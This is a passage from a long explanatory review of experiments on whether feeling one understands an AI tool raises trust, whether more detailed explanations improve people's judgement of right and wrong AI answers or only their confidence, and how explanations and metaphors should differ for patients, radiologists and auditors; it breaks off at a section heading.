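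A single questionnaire can show that people's ratings of their trust in an AI tool rise with their ratings of how well they understand it. To show that feeling one understands a tool causes trust, researchers have to change that feeling and see whether trust changes too. They usually do this by explaining the tool, but an explanation also gives people information, which could affect their trust directly. Comparing the effects of felt and actual understanding is harder still, because researchers have to change each one while holding the other steady.

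### A diagram of how an algorithm checks moles

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, asked why people are reluctant to use medical AI even though it often outperforms doctors. Their first five experiments had 2,699 participants. In one, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, then tried to explain the process and rated their understanding again. Ratings for the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for the algorithm fell only from 3.99 to 3.83, so people had overrated their understanding of the doctor more. Other participants likewise overrated their understanding of human judges and recruiters more than their understanding of algorithms.

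The researchers then tried to raise perceived understanding with a single diagram. One version showed an algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with a library of moles known to be harmless or cancerous, then sorting it as low or high risk. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes another, based on a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Some participants saw a diagram and others didn't, and all of them rated their understanding and how likely they were to use the service. In two experiments, Cadario and colleagues found these averages:

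| Experiment | Who checks the mole | Understanding, no diagram | Understanding, diagram | Willingness to use, no diagram | Willingness to use, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Doctor | 5.31 | 5.79 | 5.18 | 5.32 |
| One | Algorithm | 4.20 | 5.71 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| Another | Doctor | 5.20 | 6.15 | 5.73 | 6.07 |
| Another | Algorithm | 4.50 | 5.92 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In the first experiment shown, the diagram made people feel they understood the algorithm almost as well as they understood the doctor, and they became equally willing to use either. In the other experiment, the gap in perceived understanding shrank to about a quarter of a point, but people still preferred the doctor by more than half a point, so something besides a lack of understanding was putting them off the algorithm.

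The team also tested the idea outside the laboratory, with Google search adverts for a real skin cancer app. One advert read "Our algorithm checks if skin moles are cancerous moles". The other said the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Google showed the adverts 14,013 times over five days. People clicked on the plain advert 3.29% of the time and on the more informative one 6.36%.

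These effects are large for so little text. The diagram raised both perceived understanding and willingness to use the algorithm, but the first may not have caused the second. Someone who learns that an algorithm compares their mole with known cancers has a reason to think it works, and might want to use it for that reason alone. The diagram also gave people accurate information, so their actual understanding may have risen too. The advert is even weaker evidence, because someone worried about the shape of a mole may click on an advert that mentions shape, regardless of how well they feel they understand the algorithm. Willingness to use a service is also not quite the same as trust.

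### Tracing trust through understanding

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured trust directly and tried to estimate how much of it came through perceived understanding. In the experiment, 128 people saw seven charts that explained the outputs of AI models, such as a credit risk model and one that finds faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read the chart. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood the model and that they trusted its prediction.

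With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Trust rose for all seven charts.

Truss and colleagues then ran a *mediation analysis*, a statistical method that divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. The steps were as follows:

- The text raised each person's average rating of their understanding by 0.351 points.
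- People whose understanding rose more also tended to raise their trust more. Each extra point of understanding went with an extra 0.682 points of trust.
- Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the gain in trust that runs through understanding: 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239.
- The total gain in trust was 0.255, which leaves a direct effect of 0.016. That is too small to distinguish from zero.

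On this analysis, perceived understanding mediated 94% of the gain in trust. The pattern also held among the 75 participants who passed every attention check, and in an earlier study of 63 people who read texts by an older model, GPT-4o.

The figure of 0.682 is the weak point, because the researchers assigned the text but not the participants' feelings of understanding. It shows only that the same people tended to raise both ratings, and they may have done so for some other reason. Suppose four people read a pleasant text. Two enjoy it and raise both ratings by a point, while the other two change neither. The average gain is half a point on each rating, and each point of understanding goes with exactly one point of trust. A mediation analysis would attribute the whole gain in trust to understanding, even though both gains came from enjoying the text.

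Trusting a model could also make people feel that they understand it. A rough analysis from the published figures, with trust and understanding swapped, suggests that about 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in understanding came through trust. That is a smaller share than in the original analysis, but both shares also depend on how precisely people's answers measure trust and understanding, so comparing them can't establish which came first. Truss and colleagues write that the indirect effect does not establish a causal mechanism.

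The texts also gave people other reasons to trust the models. The researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to include any accuracy improvements reported in the source studies. Readers of the circuit-board text learned that the highlighted images had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result could increase a reader's trust in the model without improving their understanding of it, and the circuit-board example had one of the two largest gains in trust.

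The experiment didn't test participants' actual understanding, so it can't show whether feeling that one understands matters more than actually understanding. It is good evidence that the feeling and trust rise together when people read an explanation, but it doesn't show whether one produces the other.

### When understanding rises but trust doesn't

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured perceived understanding, actual understanding and trust. Their system was a simple linear model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four bands, from strong reject to strong accept. Each of the 199 participants used one of five web pages. The control page only listed the facts the model considered. The other four differed in whether they showed how those facts added up to a decision, and in whether they let people change an applicant's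 details or offered a fixed set of examples.

Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of three applicants the model would rate highest. To stop people relying on common sense, the researchers hid the names of some facts and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. The estimated averages were:

| Web page | Questions right, out of 12 | Perceived understanding, 1–7 | Trust, 1–7 |
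|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.46 |
| Workings hidden, fixed examples | 5.18 | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| Workings shown, fixed examples | 5.97 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| Workings hidden, adjustable details | 6.94 | 5.34 | 4.70 |
| Workings shown, adjustable details | 7.50 | 5.39 | 4.51 |

People who could change the details scored much higher than the control group and also felt that they understood more, but their trust hardly differed. Participants' comments suggest this is because learning how the model weighs test scores doesn't address some of their concerns. One thought the algorithm was reliable but was still uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and another wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person.

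The study was too small to be the clear counterexample it appears to be. If trust followed perceived understanding as closely as Truss and colleagues found, the page with the highest scores should have raised trust by about 0.47 points. The observed rise was 0.05, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the results don't quite rule out a rise of 0.47.

The same data give some support to the modest claim. Participants who reported more experience with technology rated both their understanding and their trust higher, although they did no better on the questions. Their higher trust therefore accompanied perceived rather than actual understanding. But people who like technology may give more positive answers to any question about it.

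Much larger experiments have used behavior as the measure of trust. Knowledge at Wharton describes two by Daehwan Ahn, Kartik Hosanagar and colleagues, with 800 and 711 participants. People estimated the chance that a couple who had met at speed dating would want a second date, then saw an AI model's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers calculated the weight that each person gave to the advice:

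(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 25%, sees that the model estimates 50% and moves to 40% has a weight of 15/25, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the model, and a weight of 1 means adopting its estimate.

Explaining how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect on this weight. Learning afterwards whether the predictions had been right had a larger effect, and participants tended to trust the model more when its advice had recently helped them. That fits the view that trust should rest on test results, although some people overreacted and stopped trusting the model after a single mistake. The finding is evidence against explanations as a way to gain trust, but it is evidence against the feeling of understanding only if the explanations made people feel that they understood the model better.

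### Explanations that persuade

Explanations change behavior in some settings. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw reasons for it, for example that the patient had pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count.

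GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. A student who at first thinks all five diagnoses equally likely should therefore give the recommended one 73 points. A student who gives it 88 points is acting as if the model were right 88% of the time. By this method, Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate students' revisions implied that the model was:

| Recommendation | Without reasons | With reasons |
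|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students relied on the model too much even when it gave no reasons, and reasons made them rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong. Reasons raised the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when the model was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the model was wrong. The paper gives several versions of these differences, from 4.3 to 6.3 points for right advice and from 4.4 to 4.9 points for wrong advice, but in all of them reasons increased reliance.

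This is evidence that explanations can produce reliance, which seems to conflict with the speed-dating result. But the explanations were of different kinds. The students received reasons about the patient, not about how GPT-4o works, so a student could find the medical argument convincing and still have no idea how the model produced it. The experiment therefore shows that people rely more on an answer that comes with reasons, which can happen without any feeling of understanding the tool.

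### People who know less about AI

If understanding AI made people want to use it, those who know more about it would want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of the 301 people in an online survey predicted this. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

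The researchers found that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. They compared 27 countries and ran six further studies, mostly using tests to measure what people knew. For example, undergraduates with lower scores were more inclined to use AI for their assignments.

Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who knows little about AI may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny, and feel awe when it succeeds. Someone who knows more will see that it can match patterns in earlier jokes. When the researchers asked about tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, it was the more knowledgeable people who were keener on AI.

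These results can't show whether feeling that one understands AI produces trust, because they concern actual knowledge and the wish to use AI. People who knew more about AI generally rated it as more capable and more ethical and feared it less, so they may well have trusted it more while being less eager to use it. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the view that people must feel they understand a tool before they will accept it. Those who found AI magical presumably did not feel that they understood it, and its mystery was part of what attracted them.

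### Explanations that contain no information

An explanation with no content would avoid much of the difficulty with the mole diagram. If it made people feel that they understood a tool, and they then trusted the tool more, the increase in trust could not be due to anything they had learned.

The idea comes from an experiment at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had someone ask 120 library users if they could use the machine first. Some requests came without a reason. Others came with a real one, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The share of people who agreed was:

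| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

People agreed to a small favour as often when given the empty reason as when given the real one, but for a big favour the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request out of habit and consider its content only when agreeing would be a burden.

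The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two attempts, with 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce the result. In another study in that paper, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason given. Letting a stranger use a photocopier is also different from trusting a machine.

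*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a mock-up of an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a weight-loss diet for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

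Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with two of those given no explanation and six of those given real ones. Nine of the ten given empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with two given no explanation and all ten given real ones. Explanations with almost no content therefore raised perceived understanding more than real ones did, and raised trust nearly as much.

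Behavior changed too. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

These differences are striking, but each group had only ten people, all with a background in computing. The empty explanations were also not entirely empty. One was that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Citing the calculation doesn't justify the recommendation, but the promise of a better result is a reason to follow it, and some people said they chose the salad to get the best result for the mother.

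Later experiments have not consistently found the effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested a website that recommended maths exercises to 37 pupils aged 13 to 18. One group saw an empty explanation, which said only that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. These pupils did not differ significantly from those who saw no explanation in how transparent they found the site or how much they trusted it. With about a dozen pupils in each group, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

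Ooge and colleagues found that real explanations raised pupils' combined trust score, but that score partly consisted of how transparent the pupils found the site. A trust score that includes a feeling of understanding will rise with that feeling, even if the feeling doesn't produce trust. The researchers also asked a single question about trust in the recommendations, and real explanations made no significant difference to the answers.

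A poor explanation may even make people more suspicious. Ooge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which empty explanations made people think an image-recognition system was less accurate. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction were less likely to follow it.

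Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, made the cleanest attempt to change only the feeling of understanding. They found that people who merely believed they could read an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood the algorithm better, even if they never opened the explanation. These people also relied more on the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers suggest that access to an explanation makes people feel empowered, and that they mistake this feeling for understanding.

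People read nothing about how the algorithm worked, so the change can't have come from learning about it. This is the best support for the claim that a feeling of understanding causes trust. It isn't proof, because a company that offers to explain its algorithm may seem more honest, and people might rely on the algorithm for that reason while also feeling that they understand it.

### Separating the feeling from the knowledge

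A decisive experiment would make people feel they understand an AI tool better without telling them more about it, then count how many of its right and wrong outputs they accept. For example, everyone could read the same page about a chat assistant and take the same quiz. The researchers would then tell a randomly chosen half that they had done better than most people, and the rest that they had done worse. This feedback would contain nothing about the assistant, so new facts about it could not explain any change in trust. The researchers would have to correct the feedback afterwards because it would be false.

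Participants would rate their understanding and their trust, and then see perhaps 40 of the assistant's answers, half of them wrong. They would accept or reject each one and earn money for deciding correctly. If the feeling of understanding produces reliance, those who received praise should accept more answers, perhaps 80% of the right ones instead of 70%, and 60% of the wrong ones instead of 50%.

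Praise could also make people more confident in general, and so more inclined to trust their own judgement over the assistant's. To control for this, other participants would receive the same feedback about a quiz on zippers. Meyers and colleagues found that failing at one subject can lower people's ratings for other subjects, so the researchers would need to check that feedback about the assistant changed ratings for the assistant more than the zipper feedback did.

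To test whether the feeling matters more than actual understanding, half of the participants in each group would also read a page of facts that help them tell right answers from wrong ones, such as that the assistant may give old prices when it hasn't searched the web. The other half would read an equally long page of unhelpful facts, such as the assistant's release date. The useful page should lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If praise changed the total number of answers people accepted by more than the useful page did, the feeling would have the stronger influence on how much they relied on the assistant, though the useful page could still have the stronger influence on which answers they accepted.

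## Whether more detail improves judgement or only confidence

The texts in the experiment by Truss and colleagues raised people's trust. An explanation that does this is useful only if it also helps people tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones. To test this, researchers count how many right and wrong answers people accept. If a longer explanation makes people accept more of both, it may only have made them more willing to agree.

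### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The researchers wanted problems that participants couldn't solve but knew enough to follow. Each person saw eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw one of these:

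- the answer alone
- the full reasoning text that R1 produced before answering
- a summary of that text
- a one-sided justification, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- two-sided arguments, in which that other model argued both for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

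This figure can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they accept enough additional right ones. It is therefore more informative to look at right and wrong answers separately. The paper gives each group's *recall*, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and its *precision*, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

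recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With the one-sided justification, for example, people accepted 75 of every 100 right answers. Those 75 made up 56.2% of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 133 answers in total, including 58 of every 100 wrong ones. The same calculation for each group gives:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust |
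|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 | 47% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 21 | 42% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 | 44% |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 17 | 44% |
| Two-sided arguments | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

Palod and colleagues also report the acceptance rates directly, and their figures are within a point and a half of these.

The study concludes that reasoning text and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The numbers don't support this for the full reasoning text. Compared with the answer alone, it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2, leaving as wide a gap between them as two-sided arguments did. People judged about 60% of the answers correctly with either kind of explanation, and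 about 53% with the answer alone. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 59% with the full reasoning text, 57% with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone.

Palod and colleagues also write that reasoning text and justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but by their own definition, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. People who read two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, which is a narrower advantage than the paper suggests.

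Even that advantage is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, two-sided arguments led to more accurate judgements than the answer alone (p = 0.032), and one-sided justifications led people to accept more wrong answers than two-sided arguments did (p = 0.017). But these were the only two significant results among twelve comparisons of people's judgements, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing the percentages directly gives p-values of about 0.15 and 0.12. Every comparison was with the two-sided group, so the paper doesn't test whether reasoning text or one-sided justifications improved or worsened people's judgement compared with the answer alone.

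After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, 72% of the two-sided arguments, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the full reasoning texts. The one-sided justifications were rated highest even though they could not have shown this, because a different model wrote them afterwards from only the question and the answer.

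People also accepted more answers, but judged fewer correctly, when they found the full reasoning text helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly in those cases, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find it helpful. The text may have persuaded them, but people who had already decided an answer was wrong may also have been less inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

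### How often the tool is right

Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong so that blind trust would be costly. Many tools are right more often than that, which affects which explanation works best. If r is the share of answers that are right, then

share judged correctly = r × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − r) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If a tool were right 90% of the time and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the experiment, they would judge about 60% of its answers correctly when shown only the answer, 67% with two-sided arguments and 72% with one-sided justifications. One-sided justifications lead to more correct judgements than two-sided arguments whenever the tool is right more than about 61% of the time, because rejecting right answers is then the more common mistake. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% accurate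 tool would judge 90% correctly.

The calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one, two-sided arguments are better even for this tool. A student checking homework might prefer the one-sided justification, while a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer to see the arguments against it. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a tool they had rarely seen make a mistake, so the experiment's percentages are only a rough guide.

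### Longer explanations and higher confidence

The explanations that Palod and colleagues compared differed in both content and length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length separately. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

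For 179 of them, the researchers varied both the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The shortest version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", and was usually about nine words long. Short explanations added a brief reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words.

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than with the phrase alone, and more confident still with a long one. But long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often people gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if they were guessing. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

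These scores are so low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of how sure the model was, so "I am sure" often came with a wrong answer. The other participants, who saw the models' default explanations, scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models computed for their own answers would have scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it appeared in their explanations.

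Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's computed probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. The matching phrases didn't help people choose better answers of their own, though, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. The results suggest that an accurate statement of how sure a model is could help users more than another paragraph of reasons, but they come from a reanalysis of existing responses, so a new experiment would be needed to confirm them.

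### Sources and visible contradictions

More detail can also mean links to sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight questions, each with two possible answers, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. GPT-4o had written the explanations in the summer of 2024, including those defending the wrong answers.

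| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when right, 1–7 | Confidence when wrong, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Explanations made people accept more of both, but the increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and accuracy reached 52.6%. Adding an explanation to the sources raised confidence further but left accuracy about the same, at 51.5%.

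Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came with nothing else, participants wanted to ask one 65% of the time. When it came with an explanation, that fell to 28%.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually went along with the wrong answer. The links also led to real and relevant pages, which a chat assistant's links don't always do.

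Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is encouraging for fuller explanations because it means some readers noticed an error they could check for themselves. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, these questions may have differed from the others in other ways, and most people still accepted the wrong answers. A summary that left out such a contradiction could remove one of the few warnings a reader gets.

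### A visible formula for apartment prices

These explanations gave reasons for an answer but did not describe how the tool worked. In an earlier series of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people notice its mistakes. The 3,800 participants, recruited online, estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula, not a language model. The formula added up amounts for facts such as floor area and the number of bathrooms.

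All participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the formula behind the predictions used either two facts or eight, and was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output, so they understood the model best by the stricter standard. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people whose eight-fact formula was hidden, although most would have done better by accepting them.

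The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's errors, even though it showed them the cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and people who saw the formula did almost as well as those who didn't. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better when they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. Those who saw all eight parts of the formula did worst, and they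 made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments.

This finding is a problem for judging explanations by whether they let people predict a system. Someone can predict that the formula will give a high price for three bathrooms without noticing that the price is absurd. Kulesza and colleagues didn't test whether full explanations of their music recommender helped people reject bad recommendations.

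### Detail about a disappointing grade

An experiment from 2016, which Kizilcec describes in *How Much Information?*, is evidence that too much detail can lower trust. In an online course, students graded each other's essays, and software adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. The 103 participants received different amounts of information with their grade. Some learned only that it came from their peers. Others also read how the software adjusted it, and a third group saw the original and adjusted grades as well. They then rated their trust, on a scale from 0 to 6:

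| Grade received | Little detail | More detail | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust rose when they read about the adjustment and fell when they also saw the individual grades. The other students showed no such pattern, and across all students the amount of detail had no significant effect on trust.

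This result doesn't show that a medium amount of detail is generally best. The study split 103 students into six small groups, so each group's result is uncertain. The fullest explanation also showed students the individual grades their classmates gave them, and a student who sees that one grade was much higher than another has a new reason to complain, whatever the length of the text. The trust score included a question about how well students understood the grading, so it partly measured perceived understanding. Kizilcec didn't test whether the adjusted grades were fair, so a drop in trust may have been justified.

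### When a system does something unexpected

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, tested the role of expectations more directly. They built a fictitious dating site and told 227 single Americans that it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, participants then received two, five or ten. The site explained its algorithm to them in detail, concisely or not at all.

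Sun and colleagues found that concise explanations worked better than detailed ones when the site delivered the promised five matches, but that detailed explanations raised perceived understanding and trust when it delivered more or fewer. Penn State, however, says a simple explanation was enough for people who received ten matches. In both accounts, people who received too few matches needed the detailed version, and those who received what they expected did not.

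People seem to have more use for an explanation when something surprises them. Someone who gets two matches wants to know why they didn't get five, the kind of comparison Miller describes. But participants rated their trust in a site that had no real matches, so nobody could judge whether its choices were good. The 227 people were also split into nine groups of about 25 each. The experiment shows when detail may reassure users, but not when it would help them catch a mistake.

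### One diagnostic tool, three readers

The right amount of detail also depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose a hospital uses software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. For every 1,000 women screened, 8 have cancer. The software flags 7 of them, but also flags 70 women who don't have cancer. A patient, a radiologist and an auditor need to know different things about this tool. Nobody has tested these explanations on all three, so what follows is partly an inference from the experiments.

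The patient has to decide whether to come back for another test. She needs to know that 7 of the 77 flagged women have cancer, or about 9 in 100. It is also true that the software finds 7 out of 8 cancers, but she might take that to mean she almost certainly has cancer. She should also know whether a radiologist has looked at the scan, what the next test involves and what could happen if she waits. She doesn't need to know how neural networks work or how the software weighs each part of the image.

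A fluent written explanation could do her harm. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which people without medical training judged pictures of skin conditions with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer alone reduced their accuracy by 14.6%, and seeing the answer with a language model's explanation reduced it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, explanations helped them more than the answer alone did. As with the science problems, the overall effect of explanations depends on how often the tool is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

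The radiologist has to decide whether a scan shows cancer. She needs to see which area the software marked and to know which kinds of scan it tends to get wrong, such as those showing scars from earlier surgery. She also needs to know if it analyses only today's images and not last year's. She doesn't need most of the details of how developers trained it, and probably doesn't need a long argument for its conclusion. The apartment experiments suggest that she should record her own reading before she sees the software's, and that a note about an unusual scan may help her more than a display of the model's calculations.

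Professional knowledge may make explanations more useful. In the skin study, primary care doctors' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7% when they also had an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But DHInsights reports that the explanations brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, which gave them a better sense of when to be cautious. It is unknown whether radiologists would benefit in the same way.

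**The auditor** has to decide whether the hospital should keep using the software. She needs its results for many patients, broken down by age, type of scanner and software version, because an average can hide a serious fault. If the software finds 75 of 80 cancers on one scanner and 13 of 20 on another, it finds 88% overall but only 65% on the second scanner. An explanation of a single scan would not reveal this. She also needs to know how the hospital confirmed which patients had cancer. She can skip the explanations for most scans, but she should read a sample from cases the software got wrong, to see whether those explanations would have misled the radiologist. She should also check what the hospital tells patients.

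### Offering detail in steps

Developers could give every reader a short explanation with the option to open more, an approach designers call *progressive disclosure*. The patient could stop after a few sentences, and the auditor could continue to the full results.

An experiment with 32 people suggests that more detail can improve judgement when it is given in steps. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), participants read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then wrote a critique of it. They received either a summary or a detailed explanation, all at once or in steps. Those who read the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques, with about as much mental effort as people who read a summary. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries. People preferred the summaries,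 although summaries didn't help them find more problems. Each group had only about eight people, so the results need a larger test. They may also depend on participants having to write a critique, which gave them a reason to keep reading.

Ordinary users often have no such reason. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, even though one click could have shown them that an answer was wrong. An unopened explanation may also do harm. In research by Ostinelli and colleagues, merely having access to an explanation made people rely more on an algorithm.

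The dating-site experiment suggests that users might open more detail when a result surprises them. But a dangerous error can produce the result they expected. If the breast-scan software misses a cancer, the patient may receive the normal result she was hoping for, and the radiologist may see no mark on a scan that looks healthy. Neither has much reason to open more detail, so the first screen should include the facts each reader needs even if they open nothing else. The patient needs to know that the software misses about 1 cancer in 8, so a new lump needs checking even after a normal result. The radiologist needs to know that the software hasn't compared this scan with last year's.

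## When metaphors and child-level explanations help or mislead

The first screen of an AI tool has room for only a few sentences, so its writers often compare the tool to something familiar, describing a chat assistant as a word-guesser, a library or a new colleague. Such comparisons are also common in explanations for children of eight or nine, sometimes called "third-grader versions". A good comparison can replace a page of explanation, but a bad one can lead readers to trust a source that doesn't exist.

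### What people carry over from a familiar thing

A metaphor invites people to apply relations they know from one thing to another. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss a classroom analogy between a living cell and a restaurant kitchen. Cooks follow recipes to make dishes, roughly as a cell uses its genes to make proteins, so a pupil who knows about kitchens already has a rough idea of how part of a cell works. But kitchens do not reproduce by dividing, as cells do, and the analogy omits the processes that control which genes are active. A perfect analogy is often impossible to find, and Gray and Holyoak think this one can still be valuable if the teacher recognises its shortcomings, because it brings out the most important relations.

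A pupil learning about cells through an analogy can't tell which of its relations hold, because that requires already knowing about cells. Someone who reads a metaphor for a chat assistant on a help page has the same problem, but no teacher to help.

Still, an analogy can help people answer questions that a text leaves open. In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel compared literal explanations with analogies in four experiments. People answered basic questions more accurately after literal explanations, but did better after analogies when a question required an inference. Predicting what an assistant will do in a new case also requires an inference, but an analogy will help only if it holds for that case.

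### Analogies that get in the way later

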